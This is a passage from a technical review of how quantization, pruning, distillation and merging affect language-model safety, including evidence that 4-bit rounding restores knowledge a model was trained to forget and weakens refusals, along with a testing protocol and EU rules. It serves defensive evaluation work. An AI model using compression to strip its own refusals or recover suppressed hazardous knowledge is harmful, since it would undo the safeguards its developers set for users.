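Margins, which help explain lost refusals, may also explain why bias can change when refusal doesn't. *QuantiBias* models rounding noise as doubling with each bit removed. Suppose a model's preference for refusing a harmful request is four times the noise at 4 bits, while its preference for avoiding a stereotype only equals the noise. The chance that rounding reverses the refusal is then about 0.003% at 4 bits and 2% at 3 bits, compared with 16% and 31% for the stereotype preference. Alignment rewards refusal directly and often, which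 should widen its margin, but it rarely rewards a model for leaving a stereotype out of an otherwise ordinary answer. Calibration data also contains few such cases.

This explanation predicts that open-ended stereotypes will become more common as precision falls, but Claude's scores on the main test barely show this. The explanation does fit the BBQ results. Qwen3.6-27B answered 97% of the questions correctly both before quantization and at 2 bits, whereas Rath and Maliakkal's smaller models chose "unknown" only 76% of the time to begin with and much less often at 3 bits. Hua and colleagues also found that uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and that training a model to be less certain before quantization made more of its answers change.

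## Does the order of the stages change the result?

The order of the stages can greatly affect a model's general quality, especially when a developer prunes after rounding to 4 bits. There is much less evidence about how it affects safety. Rounding can bring back knowledge that a developer trained a model to forget, and distillation can make the forgetting more durable. But none of the experiments below swapped the order of alignment and compression and then measured refusal or honesty.

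An order effect occurs when the same steps, applied at the same strength, produce a different model in a different order. Several published comparisons don't quite meet this definition, because the training changed along with the order.

### Why pruning and rounding don't commute

Suppose a developer wants to remove the smaller of two weights, 0.06 and 0.14, and round the other to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Pruning first removes 0.06 and rounding then turns 0.14 into 0.1, which leaves (0, 0.1). Rounding first turns both weights into 0.1, so pruning may then remove the one that was 0.14, which leaves (0.1, 0). The absolute errors then add up to 0.18, compared with 0.10 when pruning comes first.

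*Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for pruning by magnitude and rounding with a step set by the largest weight in a block. Pruning first never removes the largest weight, so the step stays the same, and the combined error is at most the sum of the errors from pruning alone and rounding alone. In the example, that sum is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. Rounding first can produce a larger error, as it does in the example, where the error is 0.18.

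On a single grid, rounding can make two weights equal but can't reverse their order, so the two results differ only where weights tie. Ties are common at 4 bits, which allow only sixteen values, and much rarer at 8 bits.

Pruning before rounding seems to do less damage than rounding first. Harma and colleagues removed two of every four weights from Llama-2-7B and rounded to 8-bit integers, trying both orders. Perplexity was 9.37 with pruning first and 14.65 with rounding first, compared with 5.12 for the original model. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the prune-first model at full precision and rounded it once at the end, but fine-tuned the other model with rounding and pruning applied at every step. In a fairer comparison, which used the much smaller OPT-125M with a 6-bit format and no fine-tuning, rounding first still produced larger errors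 at every layer.

### Should the stronger step come later?

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, reject the idea that pruning should always come first. They propose that the milder step should come first and the stronger one later, where a step's strength is how much it harms the model on its own. They measure the result with the compression order advantage:

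advantage of A → B = score after A then B − score after B then A

The main score is negative perplexity, so higher is better. If applying A before B gives a perplexity of 7 and the reverse order gives 9, applying A first has an advantage of 2.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 13B and Llama 3 8B. SparseGPT removed 5% to 30% of the weights, and QuaRot rounded weights, activations and the key-value cache to between 4 and 8 bits. In all three models, quantizing first became more favourable as pruning got stronger relative to quantization. The table shows the advantage of quantizing first when pruning removed only 5% of the model. SLEB removes whole sublayers instead of individual weights.

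| Bits | SparseGPT | SLEB |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.017 | −0.057 |
| 4 | −49.899 | −9.379 |

At 6 bits and above, the order made almost no difference. With SLEB, the difference was exactly zero because it removed the same sublayers in either order. At 4 bits, quantizing before pruning with SparseGPT raised perplexity by about 50, which would make the model unusable.

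Kim and colleagues note that in language models the gain from quantizing first is often marginal. For a developer who prunes lightly and ships a 4-bit build, their results and those of Harma and colleagues both support pruning first.

Quantizing first hurts partly because QuaRot rotates the weights to spread out large values, and this changes which weights SparseGPT removes. With 30% pruning and no rounding, rotation raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity from 6.9 to 8.5. With 5% pruning, rotation added only 0.014, so it alone can't explain the collapse at 4 bits.

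The rule also has exceptions. Kim and colleagues found that heavy retraining after compression can reverse which order is better, since the compressed weights then serve only as a starting point. This matters for alignment, which is a form of retraining. The rule also doesn't determine where alignment belongs, because it ranks steps by how much damage they do, and alignment is a change the developer wants to keep.

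### Where distillation fits

Two studies that add distillation disagree about which step should come last. Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, tried all six orders of three steps on Qwen2.5-3B: removing 30% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, distilling from Qwen2.5-7B, and rounding to 4 bits. Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Prune-Quantize-Distill*, tried four orders on small image classifiers, removing half the weights and using 8-bit QAT. The quality score in the table is a judge model's rating from 0 to 1.

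| Order | Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity | Qwen2.5-3B, quality | ResNet-18 image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4 | 0.83 | 78.4% |
| Prune, distil, quantize | 5.0 | 0.73 | 79.0% |
| Prune, quantize, distil | 5.6 | 0.61 | 79.6% |
| Distil, prune, quantize | 5.6 | 0.64 | not tested |
| Quantize, prune, distil | 34.5 | 0.06 | 78.5% |
| Quantize, distil, prune | 24.1 | 0.08 | 76.6% |
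| Distil, quantize, prune | 53.4 | 0.15 | not tested |

The disagreement is mostly about what "quantize, then distil" means. Zhou and Shen kept simulated rounding switched on during distillation, as in the QAT pipelines described earlier. Chhawri and colleagues used a 4-bit format that doesn't support training, so they had to convert the model back to higher precision, distil it and round it again. Their student never trained with the rounding used in the final model.

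In all three collapses, pruning came after quantization. Chhawri and colleagues blame quantizing early, but "prune, quantize, distil" also quantizes before the last step, and it did about as well as "distil, prune, quantize". Even so, the collapses are strange, because rounding alone raised perplexity only to 4.0, and a model in that condition should survive pruning nearly as well as the original. A fault in the conversion back to higher precision could also explain them.

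The paper's best order was not the best at following the prompt's instructions. Its score fell to 0.30 from the original model's 0.67, while "distil, prune, quantize" scored 0.48. A developer who cares whether a model follows its rules might therefore choose a different order from one who cares about perplexity.

Zhou and Shen found the same ranking of orders on all three of their main classifiers, but the best two orders were only 0.5 to 0.6 points apart. The networks also seem undertrained, because their ResNet-18 reached 78.4% on a standard set of small images where the smaller ResNet-20 in another of their tests reached 91.7%.

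### Quantization can undo unlearning

These experiments on stage order all measure perplexity, accuracy or general answer quality. The clearest evidence that a later stage can undo a safety property comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, such as copyrighted text or instructions for making weapons.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the text to be forgotten, and negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of DPO that treats that text as a bad answer. Four of their six methods also included a constraint to protect the model's other knowledge. With those four, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after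 it.

The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the original text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, KL constraint | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, KL constraint | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent, training on related text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
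| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

Rounding recovered no text from the control model in the last row, which had never learned the novels, so the text recovered from the other models must have survived in their weights. GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did.

Unlearning usually changes the weights very little because developers keep the learning rate low to avoid damaging other abilities. A typical peak rate is 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. Rounding to 4 bits erases most changes this small, so the quantized model is much like it would have been without unlearning. An 8-bit grid is sixteen times as fine, so it preserves many more of these changes.

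*QUAIL* (2026) reports that with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, the average change must be less than a thousandth of a quantization step. Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed a whole step to survive quantization. A smaller change can survive if the weight is close to a rounding boundary, but evidently too few weights crossed one to keep the text suppressed.

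As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues use a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With gradient ascent and a KL constraint, this lowered the 4-bit model's score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. It also lowered, from 51.3 to 35.5, the model's score on related material it was meant to remember.

Later work confirms the problem and offers other fixes. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) finds the same failure on Llama-2-7B and proposes training low-rank adapters instead. QUAIL adds a loss that changes the model's outputs enough to move weights across rounding boundaries. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that small rounding errors can shift without undoing the unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) reports little recovery of copyrighted text or hazardous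 knowledge at 4 bits, though with some loss of general ability. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that 4-bit models generally still retain more of the forgotten text than 8-bit ones.

4-bit rounding probably undoes refusal less than it undoes unlearning, since most of the audits described earlier found much smaller changes. This may be because refusal usually comes from SFT as well as preference training, and SFT moves the weights much further. Refusal taught only through a very small update would be closer to the unlearning case. Zhang and colleagues didn't try quantizing first and unlearning afterwards, so their result shows that one stage can undo another, but not that the reverse order works better.

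### Distillation can make unlearning last

An unlearned model can look safe in every ordinary test and still regain the knowledge it was trained to forget after brief fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distilling the unlearned model makes that knowledge much harder to regain.

Researchers trained 100-million-parameter models on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then used three unlearning methods to suppress the Korean. Next, they trained a new model of the same size, starting from random weights, to match the unlearned model's output probabilities. To test each model, they fine-tuned it on Korean at several learning rates and kept the result in which it relearned fastest. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the ones that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model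 that had never seen Korean. A second experiment, which removed multiplication and division, gave similar results.

A separate test by Lee and colleagues shows why. They trained a model that knew Korean to match the outputs of one that didn't, until the two were almost indistinguishable. The retrained model still relearned Korean quickly, but a model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs did not. The ability therefore stays in the old weights even when the outputs no longer reveal it, and a student that starts from random weights learns only from the outputs.

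A distilled student learns only what appears in its teacher's outputs. This limit can leave the student without refusals, but it helps unlearning because the student doesn't acquire a suppressed ability that never appears in those outputs.

The benefit probably depends on the random start. Developers often begin with a pruned copy of a larger model, as Meta did for Llama 3.2, and such a copy could still contain the suppressed knowledge. Training from scratch is also expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore tried shrinking the unlearned model's weights, adding noise and then distilling the original unlearned model into the damaged copy:

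starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise

A larger α removes more of the old model, but the damage takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also made unlearning more durable on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, but the cleanest comparisons come from very small models.

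### Quantization loss at each stage of SmolLM3

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, has public checkpoints from each stage of its training. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, rounded these to 3 bits with GPTQ and measured the relative increase in loss:

quantization damage = loss after rounding / loss before rounding − 1

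Training on long documents reduced the damage from quantization, and a later stage that taught general reasoning greatly increased it. SFT and then preference training reduced it again, so alignment didn't make this model harder to quantize, at least by this measure.

The released model is a merge, with 90% of its weights from the preference-trained model and 10% from the reasoning-stage checkpoint. It suffered less damage than either parent. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the same benefit when OLMo 2's developers averaged several training runs, and suggest that averaging leads to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do less harm.

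This is an argument for merging before quantizing, but the evidence covers only loss and benchmark accuracy. SmolLM3's merge could have made the model somewhat less safe, as moving Gemma-3-12B towards its pretrained model by the same proportion did. However, SmolLM3's merge moves towards a checkpoint that had already received more training than a pretrained model.

### An experiment that would settle the question

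Cha and Cho came closest to the right experiment when they swapped the order of alignment and distillation, but they measured reward on texts unrelated to harm. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kolbeinsson and colleagues on how knowledge editing, compression and unlearning interact, but it concerns what a model knows more than what it refuses to do.

A decisive test has to start from models without safety training. If it used released chat models, alignment would come first in every pipeline. SmolLM3 at 3 billion parameters, Apertus at 8 billion and OLMo 2 at 7 and 32 billion would be suitable, because their developers published earlier checkpoints. For 4-bit quantization, the experiment would compare these pipelines:

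| Pipeline | Weights that receive safety training |
|---|---|
| Align → quantize | 16-bit |
| Quantize → align | Rounded to 4 bits in the forward pass |
| Half of alignment → quantize → other half | 16-bit, then rounded |
| Align → quantize with a method that protects safety | 16-bit |
| Align only, as a control | 16-bit |

Every pipeline would use the same examples of refusals, harmless borderline requests and honest answers, including "I don't know". The protective quantizer would take its calibration data from that set too. All four compressed models would end up on the same 4-bit grid. The researchers would then repeat the comparison in a format where ordinary post-training quantization does more damage.

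Pruning, merging and distillation each need their own version of the comparison. The distillation data in align → distil should include the same harmful prompts as the safety training data in distil → align. Otherwise the comparison would mostly measure how much safety data each student received. Even with equal data, the two orders use different amounts of compute, because aligning a small student takes less than aligning a large teacher. Researchers should therefore run the comparison once with equal numbers of training steps and once with equal processor time.

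The tests would cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, forced openings and an adaptive attack with the same search budget for every build. They would also measure over-refusal, general ability, and accuracy on factual questions with and without pressure to give a false answer. People who don't know which pipeline produced a reply should label the cases where two builds disagree.

Kaya's artificial rounding errors give a rough idea of how many runs this needs. Across the six shuffled and random builds of each model, compliance had a standard deviation of about 2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. If the standard deviation is 5 points, using 16 random seeds per pipeline would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Three seeds would reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Results may vary more between training runs than between rounding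 errors, so a pilot should measure that variation first.

Training the smaller models takes little compute. Liu and colleagues needed 19 minutes for 100 steps, so 100-step runs for 16 seeds of each of the four compressed pipelines would take about 20 hours on one 80 GB processor. Simulated rounding and longer safety training would add to that, and adaptive attacks on the 64 builds would probably take more compute than the training.

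The researchers should decide in advance what would count as an improvement, such as a 5-point lower success rate for adaptive attacks with no more over-refusal and no loss of honesty. If quantize → align meets that standard on most models, developers would have good reason to pay for training in compressed form. If the results vary less between pipelines than between repeated runs of the same pipeline, order matters less than testing the particular build.

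## Recommendations for choosing an order and testing each build

Testing the released build matters more than choosing the best order. Kaya and Kadadekar both found that builds of the same aligned model can refuse differently, so a good pipeline can still produce a bad build.

Developers could skip some of this testing if a cheaper measurement reliably identified the builds that had changed. The measurements that researchers have tried don't:

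| Measurement | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Bits per weight | Two builds of Qwen2.5-3B use 5.00 bits per weight. In Kaya's forced-start test, one complied 4.1 points more often than its original and the other 1.2 points less |
| Loss on ordinary text | Of Kaya's three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least at 4 bits but had the largest change on jailbreaks |
| Text quality | Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways. In every pairing, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others |
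| Uncertainty about the first token | It didn't distinguish Kadadekar's dangerous builds from the others |
| Rounding error in neurons linked to safety | It was 1.39 times as large as in other neurons, but in safe builds as well as dangerous ones |

A recipe that kept some of Qwen2.5-3B's layers at 6 bits didn't help either. It shifted compliance by 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the default 4-bit build.

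Two quick checks did better, but both use the model's replies to harmful prompts, so they are small refusal tests. Kadadekar's index of changes in refusal wording flagged every dangerous build even when that build was left out of the calibration, but it would need recalibrating for other software. The 20-prompt check by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou helps a host choose a repair for a compressed key-value cache. A publisher with dozens of files could use checks like these to decide which to test first, but not to approve a build.

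A full test is practical for small models. The study's 207 steps of building models, generating replies and judging them took about 108 hours, or roughly half an hour each. Kaya ran all of it on one Apple M2 Pro computer with 16 GB of memory.

### Choosing an order

The order still affects how likely a build is to pass and how much a repair will cost.

| Situation | Recommended order | Strength of the evidence |
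|---|---|---|
| Developer who controls training | Prune if necessary → align → quantize → test | Moderate for mild quantization, weak for harsher formats |
| Team that fine-tunes and then quantizes | Fine-tune with safety examples → test → quantize → test | Fairly strong |
| Team that merges public models | Test each parent → merge → align → quantize → test | Moderate for testing parents, weak for aligning afterwards |
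| Team that distils a small model | Align the teacher → distil with refusals → align the student → quantize → test | Moderate for training the student, weak for aligning the teacher first |
| Host that only converts weights | Start from the aligned 16-bit model → quantize mildly → test | Moderate, but mostly from small models |

**A developer who controls training** should align the full-size model first, mainly because every later build can then start from it. Audits of models with up to 9 billion parameters mostly found little change in refusal at 8 bits, so aligning each build separately would rarely be worth the effort. Pruning should come before alignment, because heavy pruning removes refusals and later safety training can restore them. Pruning should also come before 4-bit rounding, since the reverse order badly damaged text quality in several experiments.

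For formats that round activations as well as weights, the developer can finish safety training on the rounded model. OpenAI and Meta have released models trained roughly this way, so it is practical. No direct comparison shows that it produces better refusals than aligning the model before rounding it.

**A team that fine-tunes and then quantizes** should include refusals and harmless borderline requests in its training data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the training data affected refusal far more than the number of bits did. Several other teams also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal and that safety examples restored much of it. This is the best supported of the five recommendations, but the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

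The team should test the fine-tuned model before quantizing it. If it has already lost refusals, the training data needs fixing. If only the quantized build has lost them, another quantization format may solve the problem. If that fails, the team can try preference training on the quantized model.

**A team that merges public models** should test every parent with jailbreaks and leave out any whose refusals have been removed. Ma and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and saw compliance rise steadily as they merged in more of an uncensored model. Aligning after the merge is sensible because merging can overwrite safety training, but the main evidence for this order is that Cohere used it to build Command A. A team that can't do more training can instead reduce the problem parent's share of the merge. Quantization should come last, since SmolLM3's merged model lost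 less from rounding than either parent, although that result is about general loss, not refusal.

**A team that distils a small model** can't count on ordinary answers to teach the student to refuse. The distillation data should include harmful requests with clear refusals, as well as harmless borderline requests, and the student should then get a short round of safety training. On average, this training improved refusals in all six DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Aligning the teacher first is a precaution against passing on its faults. Cha and Cho's experiments also favour this order, but they didn't test refusal.

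**A host that only converts weights** should use 8 bits if the model fits in memory. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M is a reasonable first choice because two audits of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters found only small average changes. It isn't automatically safe, and Kadadekar treats the slightly larger Q5_K_M as the lowest precision to consider, though that also needs review. The host should convert from the 16-bit original, because converting from someone else's 4-bit file would round the weights twice. It should also test the settings it will serve with, because a compressed cache or fewer active experts can weaken refusal even when the weights are unchanged.

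### Testing a build step by step

1. **Run the original and the build under the same conditions.** Use the same prompts, system prompt and chat template, and temperature 0. Kaya also fixed the date in Llama's template, which otherwise inserts the current day into every prompt. If the build needs different software, run a 16-bit copy in that software too. Record a hash of the file, so that others can tell which copy the results cover.

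2. **Add an 8-bit build for comparison.** It shows how many labels change when the weights barely do. Kaya also regenerated 100 replies from each of two unchanged models and got identical text, which ruled out random variation in the software. If the 8-bit build shifts as much as the 4-bit one, find out why before blaming 4-bit rounding.

3. **Use both harmful and harmless prompts.** The harmful set should include plain requests, jailbreaks and replies with a forced compliant opening. The harmless set should include plain requests and requests written like jailbreaks. Report each group separately, because a change in one can disappear in the total. Keep the prompts used to choose a format or repair separate from those used for the final test.

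4. **Test honesty separately.** Ask factual questions with and without a user pressing for a false answer, and include questions whose correct answer is "unknown". For an agent, add tasks in which a step fails, and check whether its final report mentions the failure.

5. **Attack merged models adaptively.** Run a search for successful jailbreaks on the merged model and its aligned parent, with the same number of attempts for each. Include a fixed list of jailbreak templates as well, since either kind of attack can miss weaknesses that the other exposes.

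6. **Use two judge models and check their work by hand.** Choose judges from different model families. Kadadekar's two judges agreed on 98.0% of labels on a bias test but only 73.8% on TruthfulQA, so honesty tests may need more human checking. Let replies run long enough to show whether the model complies. In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge and the human disagreed on 27.9% of replies that hit the length limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it.

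The human checker shouldn't know which build wrote which reply. They should label every pair in which either judge scored the two replies differently, plus a random sample of the rest that is large enough that one label can't move the result much. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found neither reply harmful in 393 pairs, and Kaya labelled 25 of them. Each labelled pair therefore stood for about 16 prompts, so one more disagreement could move the estimated shift by 2.8 points. Labelling 100 pairs would have reduced that to 0.7.

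### How many prompts a test needs

A paired test depends on churn, c, and the shift the developer wants to detect, d. If x of n prompts change from refusal to compliance and y change the other way, then c = (x + y)/n and d = (x − y)/n. Even if the build has no overall tendency to comply more or less, chance will usually move d away from zero by about √(c/n).

For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level, the number of prompts is approximately

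n = [1.96√c + 0.842√(c − d²)]² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power. Detecting a 5-point shift when 12% of labels change requires (0.679 + 0.289)²/0.0025, or about 375 prompts. If 18% of labels change, it requires (0.832 + 0.355)²/0.0025, or about 563.

| Labels that change | 3-point shift | 5-point shift | 10-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 696 | 249 | 61 |
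| 12% | 1,045 | 375 | 92 |
| 18% | 1,568 | 563 | 139 |

Churn varies by model and format. In Kaya's tests, Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. A developer can estimate churn with a small pilot or plan for 18%.

These numbers apply to each group of prompts separately. For example, WildJailbreak's 210 harmless prompts are enough to reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more at the churn Kaya saw in Llama-3.2-3B. Testing many builds also raises the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the significance level by ten to correct for ten tests raises the number of prompts needed from 375 to about 640.

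### A rule for release

A small test can miss a large shift, so the lack of a statistically significant shift doesn't show that a build is safe. A better rule uses the 95% confidence interval for the change in each harmful outcome: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or giving false answers. The build passes if every interval is entirely below +5 points. If an estimate is below +5 but its interval reaches +5 or higher, the developer should test more prompts, up to a limit set in advance. If any estimate is +5 or more, the developer should repair the build or choose another format.

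The sample sizes above also work for this rule. At 12% churn, a build with no real shift has about an 80% chance of passing when tested on 375 prompts. The table applies the rule to some of Kaya's results.

| Build | Outcome | Change in points (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Q4_K_M | Compliance, forced start | −1.2 (−4.4 to +2.1) | Pass |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Q4_K_M | Compliance with jailbreaks | +2.5 (−0.8 to +6.0) | Test more |
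| Qwen3-4B, default 4-bit | Compliance with jailbreaks | +3.8 (+0.2 to +7.5) | Test more |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | Compliance, forced start | +6.2 (+2.8 to +9.8) | Repair or replace |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | Refusal of harmless requests written like jailbreaks | +5.7 (+1.4 to +10.0) | Repair or replace |

Kaya's margin for treating two builds as equivalent is five points, which is too loose when the original rarely complies with harmful requests. Without a forced opening, the default 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave nearly three times as many harmful replies as the original. It would still pass, because the interval for the change, +1.2 to +4.3 points, falls within the margin. For the most dangerous requests, such as help with weapons, a single new harmful reply confirmed by a person should be enough to stop the release.

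The original model also has to meet a safety standard, because a build that matches it exactly will be no safer. The 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B, for example, complied with nearly half of the jailbreak prompts.

### What the rules require for modified models

The EU's AI Act places its strictest testing duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that distils, quantizes or merges its own model is still developing the same model, so its duty to assess and reduce risks continues through those steps. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European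 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the training compute total for a distilled or quantized version must also include the compute used to train the original.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) requires a new risk assessment when a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, including through further post-training. If the provider changed the model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed version. The chapter doesn't mention quantization, distillation or merging.

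A 4-bit build that lost many of its refusals could plausibly trigger this rule, while an 8-bit build that matched its original probably wouldn't. But a provider may not know which kind of build it has until it tests refusal. The code also asks providers to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as stages of development. A provider that made compression one of those points would have the test results it needs to judge whether the rule applies.

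Another part of the chapter reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. The model must score no higher on capability tests, and there must be no known difference in its behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. Most quantized builds would easily meet the first condition. A provider might meet the second only because it hadn't tested refusal, so that condition is weak protection against the failures that Kadadekar describes.

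When the code does require a full evaluation, its standards resemble the procedure above. They include adequate sample sizes and statistical power, measures against labelling bias, and tests of safeguards under attacks such as jailbreaking.

The chapter's lead drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Ordinary quantization uses almost no compute. Even distillation on 6 billion tokens, the most that Xin and colleagues needed to repair a quantized model, would use well under 0.1% of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens. Most volunteers and hosts therefore have no duty under these rules to test the builds they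 publish or serve.

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Developers' own safety frameworks can leave a similar gap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in the first two areas and concluded that it stayed below the "High" threshold. OpenAI argues that tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it. This is a demanding test of deliberate misuse, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary user's 4-bit copy will still refuse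 the requests that the original model refuses.

A build that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original model could also pass the long-output test in vendor verifier, Moonshot's tool for checking hosts. Developers who offer such tools could add a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, along with the original model's replies, so that every host can run the paired comparison without running the full-size model.
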